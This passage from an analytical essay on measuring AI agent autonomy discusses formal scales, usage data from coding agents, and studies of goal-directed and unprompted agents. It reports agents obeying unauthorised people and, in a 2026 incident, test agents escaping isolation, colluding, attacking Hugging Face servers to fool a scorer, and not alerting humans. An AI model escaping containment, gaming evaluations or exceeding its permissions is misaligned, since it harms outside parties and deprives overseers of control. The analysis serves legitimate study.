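| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | The same, for each of four functions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SAE | How much driving the car does without a driver | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | The range of tasks and the absence of oversight | Yes | Partly | No | No |
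| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, goal complexity | The difficulty of the goals | No | Partly | Top level only | No |
| Feng and colleagues | How little the agent's work involves the user | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Counting layers inside the agent

Marcus Huber proposed a different kind of measure in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, a paper for a 1999 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store their beliefs, their goals and the plans they have committed to as separate data structures, and Huber measured how well an agent's design insulates each one from outside influence. He did so because he objected to definitions like Luck and d'Inverno's, under which an agent with motivations counts as autonomous even if an outsider completely dominates those motivations.

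Autonomy can be measured by the number of layers between an outside influence and a structure inside the agent, such as its beliefs or goals. A layer is either a reasoning step, at which the agent could reject the incoming information, or a new representation of that information. If there are several routes in, the one with the fewest layers counts. A value of 0 means outsiders can write directly to these structures, and an infinite value means nothing outside can affect them.

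Huber applied this to JAM, a BDI system he had built. The normal route to a new intention has five layers: JAM generates applicable plans, represents them in a list, selects one, represents it as a candidate intention, and adopts it. Two other routes have only three layers, so JAM's autonomy for intentions is min(5, 3, 3) = 3. For beliefs, goals and the library of plans, the score is min(3, 3, 1) = 1, because an optional procedure called the Observer can change all of these directly. Removing the Observer would raise each of those scores from 1 to 3.

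Unlike the scales above, this measure gives a separate number for goals. Its number for intentions is close to plan autonomy. It has no number for motives, but it has one for beliefs, which would have been useful in the glove case. However, it counts a layer whether or not that layer ever stops anything. Huber calls the score of 1 for plans a little misleading, because a hostile plan that got into JAM's library might never run, though it would have complete control of the agent if it did. He also concedes that designers could add layers that raise the score without any real benefit. With a language model, it is unclear what to count as a layer. The glove supplier's listing went into the model as text and an order came out, and we could describe what happened in between as one layer or as a hundred.

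### Agency as a point in a space

*Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, measures agency, but its method is also useful for measuring autonomy. It rates a system on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and intentionality, which is the ability to act for reasons. The ratings place the system at a point in a five-dimensional space.

Autonomy is only one of these dimensions. For Dung, a system has minimal autonomy if it can start acting without someone activating it, which ChatGPT cannot do if it waits for a prompt. It has high autonomy if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. Cats score highly because they acquire new preferences during their lives. This dimension therefore combines starting an action, which belongs at the bottom of our four levels, with developing new goals, which belongs near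 the top.

Dung's rule for comparing systems is more helpful. System A has more agency than system B if A is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. To apply the rule, we only need to order systems on each dimension, so we don't have to decide how much planning is worth how much efficacy. If A is higher on one dimension and B on another, we can say so, but there may be no answer to which has more agency overall. Many pairs of systems therefore have no overall ranking.

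### How far an agent steers towards an outcome

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, measures intentional behaviour with two numbers called agency and the intention quotient. The measure starts from a Markov decision process, which is a model that lists the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. From this model we can work out the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching some outcome, *l* and *h*, that any way of acting would give. The agent's own way of acting gives a probability *p* somewhere between them. Agency is the distance *h* − *l*, which shows how much difference the agent could make. The intention quotient is the agent's position within that range:

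*q* = (*p* − *l*) / (*h* − *l*)

Suppose the outcome is that the surgical department still has gloves when the three-week delay ends. If the agent tried to run the stock down, the probability of this outcome would still be 0.1, because another ward might lend some gloves. With the best possible purchasing it would be 0.9, and with the agent's actual purchasing it is 0.7. The agent's agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. This means its purchasing raised the probability three-quarters of the way from the lowest value it could have produced to the highest.

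We need both numbers because if the lowest probability were 0.69, the highest 0.71 and the agent's 0.705, the quotient would again be 0.75, but the agent could hardly have affected the result. If the two extremes are equal, the formula divides by zero, which is reasonable because an agent that makes no difference gives no evidence of what it was steering towards.

A high quotient does not show who chose the outcome. The purchasing agent steered towards having gloves because the supply manager told it to, so its quotient of 0.75 does not measure goal autonomy. A high quotient for an outcome that nobody had assigned could be evidence of goal autonomy. For example, a high quotient for buying from suppliers that treat their workers well would suggest that the agent had a goal of its own. But side effects can also have high quotients. An agent that always buys from the fastest supplier might come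 close to the maximum probability of buying poor gloves without aiming to buy them.

The quotient is hard to calculate in practice because it requires a model of the possible states and their probabilities. Researchers can write one for a simulated car and a pedestrian, but nobody has one for a hospital's suppliers. The highest and lowest attainable probabilities also depend on which actions we count as available. If we include only approved suppliers, the highest may fall from 0.9 to 0.8, which raises the same agent's quotient to about 0.86.

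### Two agents with the same average

Here, each of the four readings in an autonomy profile is the share of decisions at that level that the agent, rather than its principal, makes. The two profiles below are invented examples.

| Illustration | Action | Plan | Goal | Motive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Agent B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

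Each row adds up to 1.92, so both averages are 0.48. Agent A takes 97 of every 100 actions without asking and usually chooses its own plan, but other people set four-fifths of its goals, and it picks none of its basic concerns. Agent B picks most of its goals but must ask before 60 of every 100 actions. With agent A, the hospital's main worry would be bad suppliers. With agent B, staff would see most orders before they went out, but they might approve, one at a time, the steps towards something nobody at the hospital had wanted.

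An average also depends on how much weight each level gets, and equal weights are a choice too. If actions count double, agent A scores 0.58 and agent B 0.46, but if goals count double instead, A scores 0.42 and B 0.53. There is no neutral way to choose between these weightings, because the right one depends on what we want to know. Dung's rule seems to give the correct answer, which is that neither agent is more autonomous than the other, since A is higher on actions and plans and B is higher on goals and motives.

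A regulator with a thousand agents to inspect may not be able to read a thousand profiles, but does not need a single score as a rough warning. To set the score's weights, the regulator would have to know which kind of freedom was dangerous, and could then look directly at each agent's measurement for that kind.

### Ranks and quantities

Most of the numbered scales are ordinal, which means they rank levels without measuring the distance between them. A level 4 car is not twice as autonomous as a level 2 car, and the step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. Averages of ordinal numbers can therefore mislead. Suppose one agent has levels 1 and 5 on two scales, for an average of 3, and another has levels 3 and 4, for an average of 3.5. If we relabel the top level as 10 instead of 5 without changing its description, the first agent's average rises to 5.5 and it now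 ranks above the second.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel face a similar problem when they score efficacy. They combine an agent's degree of impact with the type of environment it works in, so a limited agent in the physical world gets the same score, E.3, as a stronger one that acts only through people. They rightly caution that these scores are heuristics and that the weighting may need to change.

Other measures are true quantities, so it makes sense to say that one value is half another. One is the human intervention rate, which Lassiter and Bent list among measures of safety. It is the share of runs in which a supervisor had to step in. But a measure can be a true quantity and still measure the wrong thing. In the week of the glove order, the intervention rate was zero because the supply manager did not open the log. The rate would also have been zero if a careful supervisor had checked the log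 and found nothing to correct.

Goodrich and colleagues propose another ratio, called fulfilment. It is the share of all the courses of events a robot's program could produce in which the robot reaches its goal. A thermostat that only has to keep a room below a given temperature scores 1 if it has enough time and a good enough air conditioner. It needs no help, though it can do very little. Fulfilment measures how well an agent manages alone, but it doesn't identify who chose the agent's goal.

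The readings in an autonomy profile are also meant to be quantities, which works best for actions and is doubtful for motives. An agent's basic concerns may change once a year or not at all, and if they don't change, the share of changes that came from the agent is zero divided by zero. Agent A's 0.00 would then have to be a judgement that only someone else could change its concerns. For motives, and perhaps for goals, it may be more honest to use ranks such as "never", "with approval" and "freely" than numbers with two decimal places.

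### What to count as one decision

An agent can look heavily supervised when its intervention rate is calculated per task, but almost unsupervised when the rate is calculated per step. If an agent does 20 tasks of 50 steps each, and a supervisor intervenes once in each of 10 tasks, the rate is 0.5 per task (10 out of 20) but 0.01 per step (10 out of 1,000).

Measuring autonomy by the money spent gives another result. Suppose the purchasing agent places 190 small orders without approval, worth 380,000 euros in total, and 10 large orders with approval, worth 570,000 euros. It decides 95% of the orders on its own, but only 40% of the spending. The hospital's finance director might reasonably prefer the second figure. A surgeon would prefer neither, because cheap gloves can do as much harm as an expensive machine.

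Autonomy is relative to another party, so the best unit to count is probably a choice that party might have wanted to make differently. The unit therefore depends on that party's interests. Choosing a supplier counts, even for an inexpensive order, but an agent that retries a search a hundred times after a website fails should not be rated more autonomous for it. Evaluators should choose the unit before looking at the results and use the same one for every agent they compare.

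We also have to count the decisions left to the agent, not just those in which it did something surprising. An agent that may use any supplier but always picks the usual one has the same plan autonomy as one that compares suppliers. A log shows only what the agent chose, so we also need the settings and instructions to find out what it was free to choose.

### Who does which part of the work

Some researchers think the idea of levels is a mistake because it treats autonomy as something the machine gains as the human gives it up. Goodrich and colleagues cite Matthew Johnson, who criticised this view and proposed "coactive design", in which engineers start from how a person and a robot depend on each other and build the robot to support that interdependence. Goodrich and colleagues also describe a method by Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in which designers list the parts of a task, assign each to the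 human or the robot, and provide a way for the human to influence the robot's part.

The levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* do not specify which tasks the agent does. In the paper's level 2 example, the agent reads and summarises the reports, while the user forms the hypotheses and analyses the data. If the agent formed the hypotheses and the user read the reports, the user would still be a collaborator and the level would still be 2, but the agent would be deciding what the research was about.

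The level can also change during a task. Safin and Balta describe checkpoints, which are fixed pauses where a human must review the work, and note that adding one lowers the effective autonomy at that step. They also describe escalation, in which the agent decides when to stop and ask. An agent with one checkpoint at the end of a forty-step task is at level 4 for one step and perhaps at level 5 for the other thirty-nine. Whether the checkpoint helps depends on what can still be undone by then. Safin and Balta count reversibility separately, as part of an agent's "agency". Staff could easily change a draft order for gloves, but not one that had already arrived.

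A profile with four readings is open to some of the same criticism. Suppose the agent reviews forty glove suppliers and shows three to the supply manager, who picks one. By the definition used for the profiles, she made the decision and the agent gets no credit for it. Yet the agent excluded thirty-seven suppliers that she never saw. A better record would list, for each important decision, who found the options, who narrowed them, who chose, and who could have refused. This is close to what Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens intended with their four functions, but it takes much more work than assigning a level.

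Levels are still useful for stating limits. "This agent never places an order without approval" is a claim that a buyer can understand and an inspector can test. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the level at which an agent operates. Such a certificate would have to say which decisions it covered. The hospital's limit was clear, but it applied only to orders above 10,000 euros and so did not cover the 8,000-euro order for gloves.

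## What present agents are left to decide, and what they decide unasked

Most of the evidence about the decisions people leave to agents comes from programming, where agents first came into wide use. Usage records show whether a user approved or stopped an action, so they cover actions and plans fairly well. Researchers studying goals and motives have had to rely on experiments and, since July 2026, on one serious incident.

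### What users leave to Claude Code

Anthropic studied two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One came from Claude Code, where the company can follow a whole session. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude models. For those agents, Anthropic can see only one action at a time.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned on automatic approval of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750. Automatic approval gave the agent action autonomy, since it could act without the user approving each action.

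Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of Claude Code's turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions behind them. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it.) Anthropic's explanation is that users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, while those who let the agent run watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. Either way, judging by the approval setting alone would overstate how much experienced users had handed over to the agent. The hospital's supply manager had the equivalent of automatic approval for small orders, but she wasn't watching them as these users watched the agent.

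Most turns are short. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

When Claude Code stopped itself, 35% of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 13% of the time it was to ask about a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. So the agent often had plan autonomy and handed some of it back, which Anthropic trains it to do. When users interrupted, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and only 5% of the time it was because they had changed what they wanted, so they seem to have corrected the means much more often than the goal.

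In the wider sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Claude itself made these classifications and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where it is relatively easy to test a result before relying on it, which is harder to do when buying gloves from a catalogue listing.

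Later data show heavier use. In a report covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic gives an average of 20 hours a week per user. Heavier use does not necessarily mean more autonomy, since a person can spend those hours approving every action. Users may also not know how much they are leaving to an agent. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people hesitated to prompt an agent because they could not tell how far it would go, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

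### Time horizon and permission

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates models' time horizons, which readers can easily mistake for a measure of autonomy. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When Anthropic published its study in February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

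Anthropic points out that the two numbers are not comparable. Five hours is how long the work would take a person, and the model might finish it in ten minutes. Making a model faster shortens its turns but doesn't change its time horizon. METR also tests models in an idealised setting, with nobody to consult and no real consequences, whereas a Claude Code turn ends as soon as the agent asks a question.

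A time horizon measures capability, but autonomy also depends on permission. Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent could complete half of the tasks that take a human buyer a full day. Its time horizon would be a day even if the hospital required a signature for every order.

Anthropic's claim that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle therefore needs other support. Some comes from the longest turns, which grew steadily. If capability alone decided how long users let the agent work, we would expect jumps whenever a new model came out. But the product and its users were changing too, and Anthropic could not separate these effects.

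### How hard models pursue a goal they are given

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the agent's average score on a task, *R*₀ is the score from random actions, and *R*\* is the score the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities. The formula resembles the intention quotient, but the upper limit here depends on what this particular agent can do. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does its best.

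To estimate *R*\*, the researchers tested each ability separately and then simulated an agent that used all of them fully. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong heights. It could repeat measurements without limit to improve its estimates. If random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, the model's measuring ability would allow 17.5 cm, and it actually builds 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.8.

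Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times per task with three, four and five blocks. Most scored below 1. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, even though they could estimate a block's height well when that was the whole task. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. The study is a poor guide to the persistence of agents in late 2026, because the models it tested are now old and it left out reasoning models, since they kept inventing the environment's replies.

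A low score could also mean that a model was pursuing something slightly different from what the experimenters asked, and behaviour alone may not show whether it was. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. The agent had to reach a goal square on a grid, and the paper compares its moves with the best possible ones. Its internal states contained a rough map of the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. As the model reasoned, its internal states shifted from information about location to information about the next move.

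In both studies, the experimenters chose the goal, so the results, like a high intention quotient, are not evidence of goal autonomy.

### Agents told to do what they want

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) examines what agents aim at when nobody gives them a task. Szeider ran six models three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's output from one cycle became its input for the next. The prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent had a memory that lasted between cycles and could message a human operator, who replied only when the agent wrote first.

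All 18 runs fell into one of three patterns:

| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Theorised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent read about ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repellent scent, and wrote a program to test it. The agent found four bugs in its own code, though it could not run code. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, was wrong, and designed a better experiment.

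These agents chose their own projects, so they had goal autonomy. They had less of it than "do what you want" suggests, because in the same prompt Szeider described them as designed for continuous exploration and told them to choose proactively what to explore. Those instructions gave them a motive to explore, and an agent that did nothing for ten cycles would have been disobeying them.

The consistency is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Szeider set the models to produce text with very little randomness. Three runs of one model from the same prompt were therefore likely to resemble each other. A different prompt might have produced different patterns.

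Other researchers are trying to build agents that choose their own tasks. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that receives prompts and feedback from a user but sets its own tasks. The paper acknowledges that no agent is completely open-ended and aims only for one that appears to choose its own goals, within limits its builders set.

### Six agents with email accounts

Szeider's agents could do little except write. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat channels, their own virtual computers and unrestricted permission to run commands. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could even edit their own operating instructions. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers worked with them and tried to make them fail.

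Many of the failures were in how the agents carried out requests. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them. One had to protect a confidential email but had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its whole email program and didn't properly check that the information was gone. On the four-level scale, it chose a bad plan for a goal someone else had set.

The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied hardly ever set their own goals. The software prompted each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed attention, and an agent could have used these checks to work through a list of its own aims. Instead, the agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously. The scheduling software was faulty for part of the study, but after the researchers repaired it, the agents still did not start working through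 their own aims without explicit instructions.

Shapira and colleagues place their agents at L2 on a scale that co-author Reuth Mirsky published in 2025, which runs from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy). An L2 agent carries out well-defined subtasks alone, while an L3 agent also recognises when a situation is beyond its competence and hands control to a person before things go wrong. By this judgement, the agents could send emails and run commands but couldn't reliably tell when to stop.

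These agents were rated L2 even though they had almost every permission their owners could give. They lacked the judgement required for L3 on Mirsky's scale, and gaining it may lead an agent to decide *less* by itself. Claude Code asks more questions on harder tasks, which resembles L3 behaviour, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments.

### The Hugging Face incident

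In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in one program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another and from the internet, and did not apply the full safeguards it uses for its public products.

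Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, got past the isolation and discovered that they could leave messages for each other.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 95% of the agents ran on a research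 model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read that the test's scorer would also check *how* an agent had obtained its flag, so they attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find information that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

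The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed another's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

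### New goals or new means?

OpenAI had told each agent to exploit one program in one way. The agents chose a new means, however bad, if they attacked Hugging Face to complete that task, but they had a new goal if they were after something else.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack, allowing more than one reason per agent. By its count, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents or the group. METR did not check the classifications in detail, and the model that made them had taken part in the attack. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more than METR does, but both describe agents that were mainly trying to pass their test.

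The attack therefore looks like a means to an end. The agents exercised plan autonomy that nobody had given them, because they made decisions about their plans that the instructions had already settled.

However, an agent can pass a test without doing what the test asks. If the purchasing agent edited the stock records so that the shelves looked full, the supply manager would not consider this a new way to keep gloves in stock. The agents that tried to fake success had replaced the goal in their instructions with getting a good score, but a good score may have been what their training taught them to pursue. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, and OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced it. The company had probably taught the model to aim at scores unintentionally.

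Some agents also gave up their own tasks to help others, volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail but might show the group how to cheat. One agent with a very large work budget left was reluctant to end its run for such an experiment but agreed after others urged it to. An agent that sacrifices its own task has a new goal, because the sacrifice does not serve that task. The sacrifice was often small, though, since many volunteers believed they had already failed.

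These agents mostly got their new goals from other agents. OpenAI lists this as one of four patterns of misaligned behaviour behind the incident, and METR suggests that agents may have taken messages on the board as instructions. An agent that volunteered to help was acting autonomously from OpenAI, but much less so from the agent that had recruited it. The agent that sent the most assignments in the early days had an impossible task of its own and aimed to get round the scorer.

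So most of the agents seem to have been choosing how to get a good score, and a minority took on goals that other agents set for them. Since 97 of the 100 agents were interested in the scorer, at least 18 of the 21 that wanted to help were too, so the helpers were not a separate group of altruists. No one ran the cleaner test of canceling the original tasks to see whether the attack continued.

### Tendencies that look like motives

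Evidence about motives is more indirect. We would expect a model with basic concerns to favour the same things in many situations, even when they did not help with its current task. There are signs of this. In Szeider's study, Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in every run and o3 always started a project. METR describes the agents in the July attack as generally inclined to help their peers, and most of them shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks.

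One objection is that such tendencies depend on what the agent has just read. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during the same kind of task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of the public ChatGPT product. A concern that mostly disappears when the surrounding software and instructions change does not look very basic. But people with stable concerns also behave differently when they have clear rules and a supervisor nearby, so the result doesn't rule out an underlying tendency in the model.

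Another objection is that even if the tendencies are stable, they come from training and the agents did not form them. Szeider thinks the patterns in his study probably reflect training data and model design. OpenAI had trained some of its agents to work in teams, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training.

Motive autonomy requires an agent to form or revise its own concerns, so a stable tendency is not enough. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents one possible way to do this by letting them edit files that included a description of their personality. But they use the word "values" only for the tendencies and limits that come from the model's provider and the agent's owner, and they make no claim about inner commitments. A direct test would require keeping the training and human instructions fixed, letting an agent work for a long time,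 and checking whether it came to favour things it had not favoured before. Szeider's runs of ten cycles are too short to show such a change.

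## Whether an artificial agent's motives can be its own

A motive that an agent acquired in training may not be its own in the way that a person's concerns are hers. Suppose the software company had rewarded its purchasing agent for fast deliveries during training, and the agent now favours fast suppliers even when nobody is in a hurry. This preference is a motive because the agent does not favour them for the sake of anything else. Philosophers disagree about what would make such a motive the agent's own.

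Philosophers have mostly asked this question about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual conditions for autonomy into competency conditions, which cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which require that the desires and values a person acts on are in some sense her own. The entry also distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have and which goes with being responsible, from ideal autonomy, which few people may ever reach. A test for machines that most adults would fail therefore tests for ideal autonomy.

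### Four tests of ownership

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that whether a person's motives are her own depends on how her desires relate to each other. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move her to act. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. According to course notes from Pomona College, his will is not free because it is not the will he wants. Frankfurt called a being with no second-order volitions a wanton. It may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

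On this view, the purchasing agent owns its liking for speed if it also wants that liking to guide its purchases. We could ask it, but its answer would be weak evidence, because the training that produced the liking also shaped the answer. Even a real endorsement would face the well-known objection that if the company could install the liking, it could install approval of the liking too, and we would then need a third-order attitude to establish that the approval was the agent's own. Frankfurt required the approval to be wholehearted and thought it didn't matter how a person had acquired it. That stops the regress, but it also means that a company could give an agent motives of its own just by training it to approve of them wholeheartedly.

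In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza based responsibility for an action on the process that produces it. The process must let the person recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern we can make sense of, and it must be able to lead to a different action when there is good reason for one. It must also be the person's own, which it becomes when she learns to see herself as the source of her actions and as a fair target for praise and blame. They wrote about actions, but the idea extends to motives. A motive is mine if I could override it or give it up for a good enough reason.

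The first part of this test is easier to run on software than on people, because we can give the same agent many altered catalogues. If it keeps buying from the fastest supplier after reading that the supplier's gloves tear, its preference for speed works like a reflex. If it switches, the preference responds to at least one reason, and it doesn't matter that the agent never chose to have it. The second part is harder to check, because a model can write "this was my mistake" without having learned anything about itself.

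For Kant, a person is autonomous when she imposes a law on herself that she could will everyone to follow. The content of that law cannot come from a desire she merely happens to have. On this view, the liking for speed has the same standing as human hunger. Neither is a law the agent gives itself, even though one came from a company and the other from evolution. The agent's autonomy depends on whether it can step back from the liking and act on a principle. Christine Korsgaard's modern version is less strict, since it also derives obligations from "practical identities", which are descriptions under which a person values herself, such as being a parent or a nurse. A system prompt can describe a model as the hospital's buyer, but that does not make the model value itself as one.

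Alfred Mele thinks these accounts leave out the past. In *Manipulated Agents*, he says that two agents can be very similar now and act in the same way, yet only one may be responsible, because of how each came to be that way. In his best-known example, Ann has made herself a hard-working philosopher over many years, while brainwashers give her easy-going colleague Beth the same values overnight. Frankfurt's test gives the same result for both the next morning. Mele thinks Beth's new values are not her own, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess and change her values.

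It is unclear when in training there is first anyone to bypass. A language model has no values before the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Later training changes a system that already has tendencies, which is closer to what happened to Beth. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an extreme hypothetical case, which it calls wrongful brainwashing. A company called OpenMind creates Emma and deletes any of Emma's beliefs that conflict with the company's aims, including the belief that humans should not dominate AI systems. The purchasing agent resembles Emma only if it could already assess its own concerns when its company began to reward speed.

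An agent's history can also support the claim that its motives are its own. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, call an agent's behaviour authentic when it comes from what that individual has experienced and learned. A single-celled organism fails this test because its reactions depend on its species. By the same test, the agent's preference for speed would be more its own if it developed from the agent's records of late deliveries than if every copy of the model shared it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but saw promise in systems that add a memory to the model.

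### The manipulation argument

If an agent's ownership of its motives depends only on its present state, a sufficiently skilled designer could build an agent that owns its motives yet does exactly what the designer planned. *Manipulation and Moral Standing* describes such an agent as living a life whose precise details someone else chose. Philosophers use cases like this to argue that nobody is responsible in a deterministic universe, where past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.

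In Mele's version, a goddess called Diana lives in such a universe and knows everything about it. She assembles a zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie grows up, reflects on his values, responds to reasons and performs the action. The argument then goes:

1. Because of how Diana produced him, Ernie is not responsible for the action.
2. As far as responsibility is concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and that of any other person in a deterministic universe.
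3. Therefore nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

If we replace Diana with the software company and Ernie with the purchasing agent, the first premise becomes the claim that an agent is not responsible for acting on motives its developer installed. Many people find this obvious. But the second premise then extends the same excuse to human beings, who did not choose their genes or upbringing either. Adding chance to the universe hardly changes this, since nobody chooses what happens by chance. Anyone who wants to excuse the machine because of its origin and still blame people has to reject the second premise by finding a difference between training and upbringing.

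Fischer rejects the first premise instead. He is a compatibilist, meaning he thinks people can be responsible even if the universe is deterministic. In *Zygote Argument Remixed* he supposes that an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceived Ernie with a specific plan for what he would do thirty years later. Fischer considers their plan irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible.

Others apply the comparison with upbringing to machines. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that goals implanted by engineers do not compromise a machine's autonomy as long as it acts on coherent reasons, because "nature and society do the same to us". *Artificial Persons* (2026) considers the objection that a language model cannot decide for itself what to value, because training must already have inclined it towards some values. The paper's reply is that requiring autonomy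 to be free of such inclinations would set too demanding a standard for natural persons as well as artificial ones.

### Is a designer different from a parent?

The obvious objection to Fischer and Hooker is that a developer chooses the model's motives. The developer can decide what to reward, test the result and train again until the model behaves as planned. Parents have a clumsier influence on a child, compete with many other influences, and often get the opposite of what they wanted.

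Whether a motive is the agent's own does not seem to depend on what the developer intended, however. Two companies could train identical purchasing agents, one by rewarding speed on purpose and the other by rewarding it because of a bug. The agents would buy from the same suppliers for the same reasons, and it is hard to believe that the bug would make the second agent's motive its own. If it did, the interest in test scores that OpenAI probably taught its models by accident would belong to them more than anything the company meant to teach them.

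Continuing control is a better reason to doubt that an agent's motives are its own. A child grows up, meets people her parents did not choose, and can use what she learns from them to revise what her parents taught her. If a company retrains its agent whenever the agent's motives drift, no such revision lasts. The agent then lacks motive autonomy from the company, because the company still decides what the agent cares about. But if the company stopped correcting the agent, and the agent could examine and drop its liking for speed, the origin of that liking would matter much less.

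A company that deliberately chooses an agent's motives bears more responsibility for what the agent does. But that does not rule out the agent being responsible too, since two parties can be responsible for the same act.

### What present systems lack

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, combine several of these tests and conclude that no current system has real autonomy. They say an autonomous agent must set and rank its own goals, have a genuine choice, and be able to reflect on its values and change them. To explain genuine choice, they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can only decide whether to drink a drop of water now or later. His options are too few for him to direct his own life. They also require attitudes such as self-respect, which a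 language model can put into words but, they think, cannot develop.

Their claim that AI systems are confined to pre-programmed objectives and unable to learn from events as they happen already looks dated. Szeider's agents picked their own projects, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face changed their plans as they learned from one another. This goes well beyond following a program's fixed objective, though it does not amount to motive autonomy.

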